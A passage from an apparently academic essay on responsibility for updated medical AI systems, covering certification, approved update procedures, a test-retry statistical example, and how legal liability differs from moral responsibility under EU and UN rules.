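| Component learns in use | Same verdict, but harder to test | Needs enforced limits or repeated tests | Usually the same party |
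| Hospital substantially modifies the system | Same verdict | Needs new evidence | May become the hospital |
| Patients or connected systems change | Same verdict | Needs new evidence, though the component is the same | Same party |
| People who understood the system leave | Same verdict | Someone else must take responsibility | Same party |
| Someone deletes old versions and logs | Same verdict, but perhaps impossible to show | Little direct effect | Same party |

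The judgments can therefore differ for one system. In the triage case, it could be true that nobody had guidance control of a decision in June, that the department will have control of similar decisions in August after testing and accepting a repaired version, and that the provider is liable for harm in both months. The January certificate is some evidence about June, but it settles none of these points.

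If only the patients change, the transfer premise is still true, but the certificate's first claim, that the mechanism is responsive enough for the job, becomes doubtful. Regulators who ask only whether the product has changed could miss this, so the AI Act also requires providers to monitor systems in use.

### One mechanism, many mechanisms or a procedure

When a regulator approves a range of future versions, it is not obvious what it has approved. The approval could cover a single mechanism if the limits of the range specify which reasons every version must respond to, and how strongly. On the functional view, all versions within such limits would be of one kind, though limits on overall accuracy alone would not be enough.

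On the strict view, the regulator has approved many mechanisms, most of which do not exist yet. This is not absurd, since a licensing authority can allow anyone who passes a driving test to drive without knowing who will pass. But the authority can do so because each driver passes the test before getting a licence, and examiners in January cannot have tested a model that the provider will train in June.

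The approval therefore makes most sense as approval of a procedure, together with limits on what the procedure may put into use. UN Regulation 156 makes this explicit by giving the update procedure its own certificate. The FDA's plans combine both elements, since they describe the permitted modifications and the protocol for making and testing them. Someone who relies on an approval of this kind does not need the original transfer premise. They can reason like this instead:

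1. The approved procedure puts a version into use only if it responds to the required reasons.
2. The later action came from a version that the procedure put into use.
3. So the later action came from a version that responds to the required reasons.

This argument doesn't require the June model to be the same kind of mechanism as the January model. Ownership can work similarly if the people answerable for the system have accepted the procedure and its results on good evidence. In the triage case, the engineers' changes would make the second line false unless the procedure covered them.

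The first line is harder to establish, because a bad version can pass any test by luck. Suppose a plan requires a new version to get at least 450 of 500 test cases right. A version whose true accuracy is 88 per cent has about a 9 per cent chance of passing. If the provider trains 30 such versions and tests each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 95 per cent. A provider can therefore follow the protocol, keep trying until a version passes, and install one that falls short of the standard. The plan needs to limit the number of attempts or require a stricter final test, and the provider should record its failures as well as its successes.

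Procedures also change, so an approval can outlast the procedure it was meant to cover. UN Regulation 156 sensibly limits certificates to three years, which forces the authority to look at the procedure again.

### Why legal answers do not settle moral responsibility

A system can remain legally the same while the decisions people make with it become worse. Schnurr imagines a hospital in which one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses the estimate to decide how sensitive the patient's alarms should be on the ward afterwards. The provider of the first system improves the estimates for elderly patients, following a plan it declared in advance. The update is probably not a substantial modification, and nobody has changed the second system, but the second system may now work less well.

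Suppose the old estimates were too high for elderly patients, so that a true risk of 8 per cent appeared as 12. The ward system gives more sensitive alarms to anyone with an estimated risk of 10 per cent or above, a cut-off its provider chose because it worked well with the old estimates. After the update, a patient with that true risk correctly appears at 8 per cent and gets less sensitive alarms. Each provider can show that its own system is legally the same and meets its specification, but the hospital's process for noticing that a patient is deteriorating has become less responsive, and someone should have checked the combination. A permitted change to a single system can matter too, as in the stroke example from Ferrario and Hatherley.

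A change can also make a system legally new without making much moral difference. For example, a provider might unexpectedly have to change a system's software architecture, which Recital 128 lists as a change that may affect compliance. The new version might still respond to every patient exactly as the old one did. If the people answerable for the system had also checked this and accepted the result, their moral position would be much the same as before, whatever paperwork the change required.

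Liability serves purposes that have little to do with control. A manufacturer may have to compensate an injured patient for a defect that no reasonable person could have prevented, partly because it earns money from the product and can insure against such losses. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence. This presumption is a fair way to decide who should pay, but a poor way to find out whether the model had recognised the patient's breathlessness. Conversely, a doctor who ignores a clear warning about an update can be blameworthy even if the patient recovers and nobody owes compensation.

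Parliament and the Council could postpone the legal requirements for triage systems until December 2027, but a provider remains morally responsible for what it installs before then.

The law can still help create the conditions for moral responsibility. When a hospital modifies a system and becomes its provider, the original provider must share information and access, which gives the hospital a chance to learn enough to take ownership of the modified mechanism. If the hospital's managers never read what they receive, the hospital has only its legal duty as provider.
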